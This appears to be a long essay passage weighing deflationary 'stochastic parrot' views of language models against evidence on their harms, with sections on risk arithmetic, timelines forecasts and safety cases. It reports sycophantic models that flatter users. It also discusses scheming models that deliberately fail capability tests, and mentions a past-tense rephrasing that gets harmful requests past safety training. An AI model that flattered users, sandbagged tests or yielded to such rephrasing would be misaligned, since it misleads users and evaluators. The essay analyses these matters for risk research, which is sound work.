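Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. (Lemley has represented AI companies in such cases.) By that test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that a federal judge in New York has yet to decide the separate question of whether training is lawful as fair use.

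The Munich court expected a Hungarian case against Google to clarify European law, but it may not. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's top court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the claimant's articles. He did address chatbots that fetch news articles from the web to answer questions. Fetching articles this way can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances, according to the press release on his opinion (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Such a chatbot does look things up, so the storage claim describes its search tool much better than its model.

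### A woman with a bicycle

If the interpolation claim is right, we should expect a system to work well for a long time and then fail badly when it meets something unlike its training examples. A well-documented case comes from self-driving cars. In 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software made no allowance for pedestrians away from a crossing, so it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time it did, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. The operator, who was supposed to take over, was looking at a phone.

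Such failures can become rare with enough data and better engineering. Waymo, a rival company, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. This result is consistent with the interpolation claim, since more driving puts more situations close to the training examples, but it limits how much harm the claim should lead us to expect.

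Some of the best controlled evidence on language models comes from medicine. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues took medical exam questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. Accuracy fell by between 26 and 38 percentage points in four ordinary models, and by 16 points in o3-mini and 9 in DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models. A doctor who relied on the original scores would have been badly misled about the ordinary models. But people also tend to find such questions harder. The smaller drops suggest that training for reasoning reduces the problem, and all of these models are now old.

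A patient's description of their own symptoms can also differ greatly from an exam question. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and what to do. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, which was no better than people using their usual sources. Some participants left out important details and others ignored good suggestions, so the models were not the only cause. The result still counts against using an exam score to decide whether a chatbot is ready for patients.

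### Nobody behind the words

According to the meaning claim, readers imagine an author who doesn't exist, so they may trust the text more than they should. Bender and colleagues give the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The translation was fluent, so the police couldn't tell from the text that it was wrong.

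Later experiments have measured this kind of trust. Steyvers and colleagues found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles wrongly. Compared with people who had no chatbot, participants did 25 percentage points better when the chatbot was right and 15 points worse when it was wrong. The difference between these two conditions was large by psychology's usual standards (Cohen's h = 0.81). Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

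These findings support the prediction about trust, but they aren't evidence that models lack meaning. Shaw and Nave planted the errors themselves, and a human adviser who gave confident wrong answers might have misled people too. The problem may also persist as models improve. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers and a careful user catches 80 of them, so 20 get through. If a better model makes only 20 mistakes but the user has stopped checking, 20 still get through.

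People can also become attached to a chatbot as if there were someone behind its text. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, not how long they used it, so lonely people may simply have used it more.

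Flattery is a harm that the parrot description gave no reason to expect. Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to reconcile, yet they rated its answers more highly. Developers probably caused much of the flattery in post-training by rewarding answers that people liked.

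### The rest of the 2021 list

Much of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* concerns harms that have little to do with whether a model understands language. The table sorts the paper's main warnings by whether they would still apply to a model that fully understood what it wrote.

| Warning | If the model understood its text |
|---|---|
| Research effort wasted on ever larger models | Much weaker, since larger models would be a route to understanding |
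| Readers trust text that nobody stands behind | Partly remains, since a system can understand a statement without being accountable for it |
| Biased text | Remains, since people who understand language also absorb prejudice |
| Leaks of training data | Remains, since a person with a good memory can also reveal secrets |
| Energy use and cost | Remains, and could grow if the model became more useful |
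| Training data too large to document | Remains, since it depends on how developers collect text |

The warning about wasted research has proved the least accurate, at least as a forecast of what large models could do. But Bender and colleagues also wanted more work on languages with little written text, and the success of models trained on trillions of words doesn't address that concern.

Their environmental argument included an estimate that developing one translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as an average person causes in 57 years. Patterson and colleagues at Google argued in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that this was 88 times too high. Their correction applies only to that estimate, and total emissions depend on how many models companies train and how much people use them. Bender and colleagues had already noted that running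 a model can use more energy than training it.

Bias is the harm that the mirroring claim most directly predicts. Developers chose GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men, according to a survey that Bender and colleagues cite. A model that mirrored such text might be expected to favour men. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), however, Karvonen and Marks had models screen job applicants and found that, once they added realistic details about the employer, the models favoured women over men and Black applicants over white ones, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Simply mirroring web text would be unlikely to produce these preferences, and post-training may have pushed the models the other way. The models were still biased, but in a direction that nobody could have inferred from the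 training text alone.

Bias does more damage when people trust the system. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, people chose candidates of different races equally often. When the AI favoured one group, people followed its advice up to 90% of the time.

### Whether talk of superintelligence is a distraction

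In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, partly because they might one day escape human control. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their two co-authors on the parrots paper replied that the letter dwelt on imaginary risks and ignored present ones, such as worker exploitation, data taken without permission, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the argument that year in a *Scientific American* essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which cited wrongful arrests, surveillance and faked pornography.

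They also think talk of superintelligence serves the companies, because a warning that a product might take over the world advertises its power and shifts blame from the people who deploy the system to the system itself. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the marketing to 1955, when researchers coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal. She argues that using the term for chess programs, translation and protein research creates the illusion of one technology that can learn anything.

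This argument combines two claims. The first, that superintelligence is a fantasy, depends heavily on the deflationary view. The second, that discussing superintelligence reduces concern about present harms, is a claim about people and could be false even if the first were true.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the second claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern.

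This is good evidence that the two concerns don't compete for the public's worry. It is much weaker evidence about governments and research funders, because a person can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but a committee has limited time and a grant can be spent only once. Gebru, Bender and Hanna could therefore still be right about those institutions, though showing it would require evidence that money or time moved from one problem to the other.

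Some measures, such as documenting training data, would serve both sides. Bender and colleagues asked developers to collect only as much training text as they could document, mainly so that others could find and correct bias. Researchers who study emergent misalignment need the same records. Vetter and colleagues had to look for the source of models' villainous traits without them.

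## How to weigh deflationary views in risk estimates

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely criminals are to break into dozens of banks next year with the help of AI agents. One of its analysts is 90% sure that they can't, because language models only recombine familiar text and such an attack would take more than that. If the analyst is right, the chance of the attack is perhaps one in a million. The insurer shouldn't use that figure as its estimate, because it leaves out the 10% chance that the analyst is wrong.

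### The risk that doubt leaves behind

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for disasters that are very unlikely but could kill huge numbers of people. They point out that an expert's estimate gives the probability of a disaster only if the expert's argument is sound. The overall probability has to include the case in which it isn't:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

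Here X is the disaster, A means the argument is sound, and ¬A means it isn't. P(X | A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound.

Suppose that the attack on the banks has a 5% chance of happening if the analyst is wrong. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the analyst's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the analyst did more work and cut one in a million to one in a billion, the total would hardly change. The insurer would learn more by asking how likely the analyst is to be wrong, and what could happen in that case.

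These numbers are only illustrative. The table gives the overall risk for some other inputs, with the analyst's own estimate still at one in a million.

| Confidence in the analyst's view | If the attack has a 0.1% chance when the view is wrong | If it has a 5% chance when the view is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 99% | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

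*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if only one such safety argument in a million contains a serious mistake, that chance is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

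Doubt about an argument can also lower an estimate. Ord and colleagues explain that it raises the estimate here only because one in a million has so little room to fall. Someone whose argument puts the chance of disaster at 99.9% should lower that figure for the same reason.

### Ways for a good theory to mislead

In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. They expected an explosion equal to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. The fallout hit a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. As Ord and colleagues explain, the designers understood the physics, but their model of this bomb left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

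They therefore split the soundness of an argument into three parts:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

T means that the general theory is good enough for the purpose, M means that the model of the particular case is good enough, and C means that the calculations are correct. The analyst's theory is the interpolation claim, and the analyst's model includes the premises that connect that claim to this product and this crime.

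Suppose the analyst is 98% sure that language models are reliable only on tasks close to their training examples. The analyst is also 90% sure that the attack would require unfamiliar work, and 95% sure that tools and further training won't get a model past the limit. Leaving aside slips in the arithmetic, confidence in the whole argument is

0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.84

So an analyst who is almost certain about how language models work should still have 16% doubt about the conclusion. Most of that doubt comes from the premises people tend to leave out.

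A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. An American particle accelerator had run for five years, relying on a safety argument, when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in that argument. After they corrected it, the estimated risk was still less than one in a trillion per year.

A second, independent argument can also reduce the doubt. The physicists who assessed the Geneva accelerator first argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. In case that was wrong, they also argued that if such black holes were dangerous, natural collisions would already have destroyed certain dense stars. The insurer could similarly check whether the banks would stop a skilled attacker. If there is a 10% chance that the analyst is wrong about AI and an independent 10% chance that the banks' defences are inadequate, there is a 1% chance that both are true. If the attack would then have a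 5% chance of happening, the risk falls from 0.5% to about 0.05%.

### When a prediction fails

The analyst's confidence should change as evidence comes in. Suppose the analyst's view gives a 5% chance that a model will pass a certain test of hacking skill this year, and the rival view, that models can do unfamiliar work, gives 50%. A model then passes. If E is that result, Bayes' rule gives a new level of confidence in the analyst's view:

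P(A | E) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47

One surprising result has cut the analyst's confidence from 90% to 47%. That raises the risk estimate in the first formula from 0.5% to about 2.6%.

A second, independent surprise of the same size would reduce the confidence to 8% and raise the risk to 4.6%. But the risk never goes above 5%, however many of the analyst's predictions fail, because 5% is the estimate under the rival view. A sceptic's failed predictions are a reason to stop relying on the sceptic's reassurance, but they don't make disaster likely.

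Under this rule, sceptics also gain credit when their predictions are right. If no model passes the test, the analyst's confidence in the deflationary view rises to about 94% and the risk estimate falls to about 0.3%. François Chollet deserves such credit for predicting that o3 would do badly on the second version of his puzzles.

If a claim predicts no behaviour, every test result is as probable under it as under its rival, so no result changes the analyst's 90% confidence in it. Salvaggio accepts that agents can now write code and rewrite it until it works, but says of the stochastic-parrot description, "The frame holds." It may well hold for Salvaggio's main concern, which is who is accountable for what agents do. But a claim that fits any behaviour also fits a successful attack on a bank. P(X | A) and P(X | ¬A) are then both 5% in this example, and the analyst's 90% confidence in the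 claim doesn't lower the risk estimate.

Someone could hold a claim that makes the same predictions as its rival for every test so far and differs only on whether the disaster will happen. The results so far would neither count against this claim nor support it over its rival, so it's hard to see what would justify 90% confidence in it.

### Probabilities that may be only guesses

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that there are three ways to justify such a number: past records, theory, and personal judgment. A car insurer can use records of past accidents. Astronomers can combine physics with data on thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable record or theory, which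 leaves only personal judgment.

Those judgments vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%. These estimates came after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. A good record doesn't show whose estimate is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster.

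This criticism is equally fair to make of the 5% in the insurer's calculation and of the one in a million. Price (2023) replies in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that people who manage risks often have to work with rough, disputed estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice.

Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, adds that numbers make a disagreement clearer than words such as "negligible" do. Hickman imagines two people, one who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second, who had given the attack an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

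The first person's numbers don't fit together. If there is a 1% chance of an event after which the risk would be one in a thousand, the risk beforehand must be at least

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, not one in a million. The mistake helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the first person had only called the risk negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to some uses of forecasts, but they think it is reasonable to forecast milestones such as test results or effects on the economy, where people can check who was right. The insurer could safely use these forecasts to update its confidence in the analyst. It shouldn't set a budget from the 0.5% alone, since plausible inputs gave estimates from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500,000. The calculation is more useful for finding which assumption the answer depends on.

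### Small chances of enormous harm

Another objection is that a large enough disaster can justify almost anything. Suppose someone claims that a new product has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing human extinction, and that extinction would prevent 10²⁰ future lives. The expected loss is

10⁻¹² × 10²⁰ = 10⁸

or 100 million lives, which would outweigh nearly every other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell is too great a risk.

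Ord and colleagues consider a similar complaint about their own method, that nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that dropping it could not plausibly do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two risks cancel. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His reply won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who think those probabilities have no good basis.

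The objection is much weaker against estimates of ordinary harm. A bank robbery has a limited cost, and evaluators can test the skills it requires. A 0.5% chance of losing a great deal of money is worth an insurer's attention, regardless of how we value future generations. For extinction, it is reasonable to ask for a plausible account of how it would happen, and some evidence for each step, before multiplying its probability by an enormous number.

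### What caution costs

Suppose a safety measure would reduce the chance of a disaster by a fraction r, and that the disaster would cost L. If money were all that mattered, the measure would be worth buying at any price below

r × P(X) × L

Say the attack on the banks would cost £10 billion and a measure would prevent a fifth of such attacks. At the analyst's probability of one in a million, the measure is worth £2,000. At 0.5% it is worth £10 million, and at 2.6%, £52 million. So the measure's value depends heavily on how much confidence the insurer places in the deflationary view.

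Some harms of restricting a technology are harder to express in money. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software in case it helped criminals. It limited exports and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later governments removed the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible.

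They expect that keeping powerful AI away from the public would require increasingly intrusive controls. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but many organisations already know how to build AI models. They also think such controls could increase the danger by leaving everyone dependent on a few companies, which would make r negative. A reader of their 2024 essay objected that they can't be confident about this either if the probabilities are as uncertain as they say.

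Price thinks the burden of proof should fall on people who dismiss a possible catastrophe. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold weather. If the engineers had been wrong, heeding them would only have delayed the launch. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want governments to restrict freedom. The two positions are compatible if the evidence required depends on the measure. Fairly weak evidence could justify keeping a register of AI accidents, while a ban on publishing models would need much stronger evidence.

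### Testing the rival view

The formula treats "the analyst is wrong" as a single possibility, but the analyst could be wrong in several ways. For example, AI agents might be skilled hackers, and banks might or might not be able to stop them easily. The 5% has to be an average over such cases. People who expect AI to be dangerous also have to state their predictions before a test. The calculation is meaningless if they decide afterward that they had always given the result a 50% chance.

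People who expected rapid AI progress have a good recent record on capabilities. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in 2025 that artificial general intelligence had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, but he found that his own forecasts were also too slow.

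Accurate predictions about capabilities don't guarantee accurate predictions about harm. For example, forecasters and experts greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory trial with a model's help. Anyone who was confident that 2025 models would turn novices into competent virologists should have become less confident after that result, by the same rule that counts against the sceptics.

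### Two positions from November 2026

Two groups published very different views of AI's future on 10 November 2026. One was the AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They want the industry to pause, or at least slow down substantially.

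Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving AI about twice as fast as it has historically, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Their own forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the author who expected the fastest progress.

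This group publishes its probabilities and changes them when it is wrong. Kokotajlo had already moved his forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). But a model that gave 4% to what happened may also be wrong about what comes next. Most of the methods Lifland and colleagues used point to 2027. That would be strong evidence if the methods were independent, but several start from the same METR estimate or from what Anthropic reports about itself. The group had also admitted earlier that its original method had serious weaknesses. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear how long a task an AI must be able to finish before it can replace programmers, or whether any length would be enough.

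Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the other position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. If AI designs a drug overnight, for instance, the clinical trials will still take years unless somebody finds a faster way to test drugs safely. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

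Neither group relies on the stochastic-parrot view, and the work of Kapoor and colleagues would give little support to someone who does. Their argument that organisations adopt technology slowly also gives little reason to lower estimates of the risk from crime, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology, as Kapoor and Narayanan note in the essay on government intervention.

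The disagreement is partly testable. Suppose someone finds the two positions equally plausible. The first implies a 50% chance (the middle of its range) that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kapoor and colleagues, who hold the second, haven't given a figure, but suppose theirs would be 5%. If such AI arrives by then, confidence in the first position rises from 50% to 91%, and if it doesn't, confidence falls to 34%. Long before then, both sides could learn something from whether expert reviewers start accepting papers written by AI agents.

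### Arguing that a model is unable

Companies have to decide whether to release a model while such disputes continue. Leading developers have published safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and what the company will do if a model has them. The frameworks are mostly about what a model can do, not whether it understands anything. Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 partly because of how much its models had helped novices. A lookup table that helped them as much would have given the company the same reason for concern.

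Developers can also write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that follows the companies' frameworks. The developer lists unacceptable capabilities and gives evidence that the model lacks them. This is an inability argument, an argument that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reported that developers then relied mainly on such arguments.

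According to *Safety Cases* (2024), a typical inability argument has six parts:

1. A red team, which is a group of testers who think like attackers, works out how people or the AI could cause the harm.
2. The red team designs simpler "proxy tasks" that the AI would have to be able to do in order to carry out those plans.
3. The AI fails the proxy tasks even after the developer trains it to do them.
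4. That training would have brought out the necessary abilities if the AI had them.
5. The AI will keep failing while it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding dangerous plans to compete with real attackers and with the AI itself.

A safety case that argues a model is unable to cause some harm has the same form as the argument that a stochastic parrot can't be dangerous. Both rest on the claim that the harm requires an ability the model lacks. In a safety case, though, the evidence for this claim is that the model tried proxy tasks and failed. The safety case also assumes that attackers would need the model to do those tasks, which would be false if they found a plan that didn't require them.

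Once a model passes tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer can no longer argue that it is unable to cause serious harm. For a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will prevent serious harm, which is harder to show than that a model failed a test.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* says in a footnote that an inability argument could in theory rest on understanding the system instead of testing it. Such an argument would work for ELIZA, but nobody understands a large language model well enough to make one for it.

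### From the test to the world

Anyone who uses a test result to predict what a model will do elsewhere makes assumptions about how the model works. A system that only continues familiar patterns wouldn't deliberately fail a test to appear harmless, but a scheming one might. The fourth part of an inability argument assumes that training reliably brings out hidden abilities. So an evaluator who takes a failure at face value assumes something about how the model works, or about how well the training prevents deliberate failure.

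The fifth part assumes that changes to the surrounding software won't matter much. That assumption is risky, because GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by thirty points with an adapted set-up. Lin recommends that anyone describing a model's capabilities always specify the tools, the surrounding software and the settings used to generate its text.

Testing what a model can do also differs from testing what it tends to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that we learn little about when a system will attempt a task by showing that it can complete it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current tests measure both ability and tendency unreliably, and that they can't anticipate every way a model might fail after release.

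Some arithmetic shows how little a clean record can prove. Suppose a model behaves well in all of n tests, which are a random sample of what its users will ask. If q is the true rate of bad behaviour, the chance of such a record is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

q ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean tests, the true rate of bad responses could still be as high as 0.1%. With a million requests a day, that would be 1,000 bad responses daily. The real situation is usually worse, because tests aren't a random sample of what users will ask. More tests can't make up for that without some idea of how the model will handle requests unlike those tested.

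The interpolation claim, that models are reliable only close to their training examples, is useful for estimating risk, but it isn't reassuring. Models also learn from examples which requests to refuse, so the claim predicts that rewording a harmful request can get it past safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this happening when someone rephrased harmful requests, for example in the past tense. A model that had grasped why a request was harmful should have refused it in either tense.

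The same belief can therefore lower one part of a risk estimate and raise another. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can help with a crime, and a 5% chance that its safeguards fail if it can. The combined chance is 1%. A sceptical colleague then persuades the evaluator that the model is worse at unfamiliar work than it looks. The evaluator halves the first estimate to 10%. But the evaluator should also trust the safeguards less, and so raises the second estimate to 20%. The combined chance doubles to 2%.

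### Measures that help either way

Since neither tests nor theories remove the doubt, it makes sense to look for measures that would help whichever view is right. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, calls these "no regret" policies. They include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and helping defenders use AI. The table gives examples of measures that would be useful under two views of what models can do.

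| Measure | If models mostly recombine familiar text | If models can also make discoveries or pursue goals |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders | Makes it harder to follow a published method | May also stop a new method, if the screening recognises the material |
| Hospitals, power grids and software makers use AI to find and repair flaws | Removes the familiar flaws that most attackers look for | Leaves fewer weaknesses for a more inventive attacker |
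| A person approves an agent's large payments and deletions | Catches mistakes in unusual situations | Limits what an agent with a bad goal can do |
| Companies report serious AI incidents | Helps others find out where models are unreliable | May give early warning of new abilities |

Calling these measures "no regret" is a slight exaggeration, since they all take money and work. They may also be too weak. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, reporting incidents and screening DNA won't be enough to manage the arrival of AI that can do its developers' research for them.

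Other measures help under one view but do harm under another. Narayanan and Kapoor want to encourage competition among AI companies, partly by letting developers publish their models' weights, so that more people can use AI for defence. They concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course.

Governments can prepare for that by paying for research that would settle some of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest "adversarial collaborations", in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Hickman describes an earlier collaboration on AI risk that traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview, so quick agreement is unlikely. The insurer's analyst and a colleague with the opposite view could still choose a hacking test together and write down how likely each thinks a model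 is to pass it. They could also agree beforehand that if a model passes, the insurer will cover only banks that require a person to approve large transfers.
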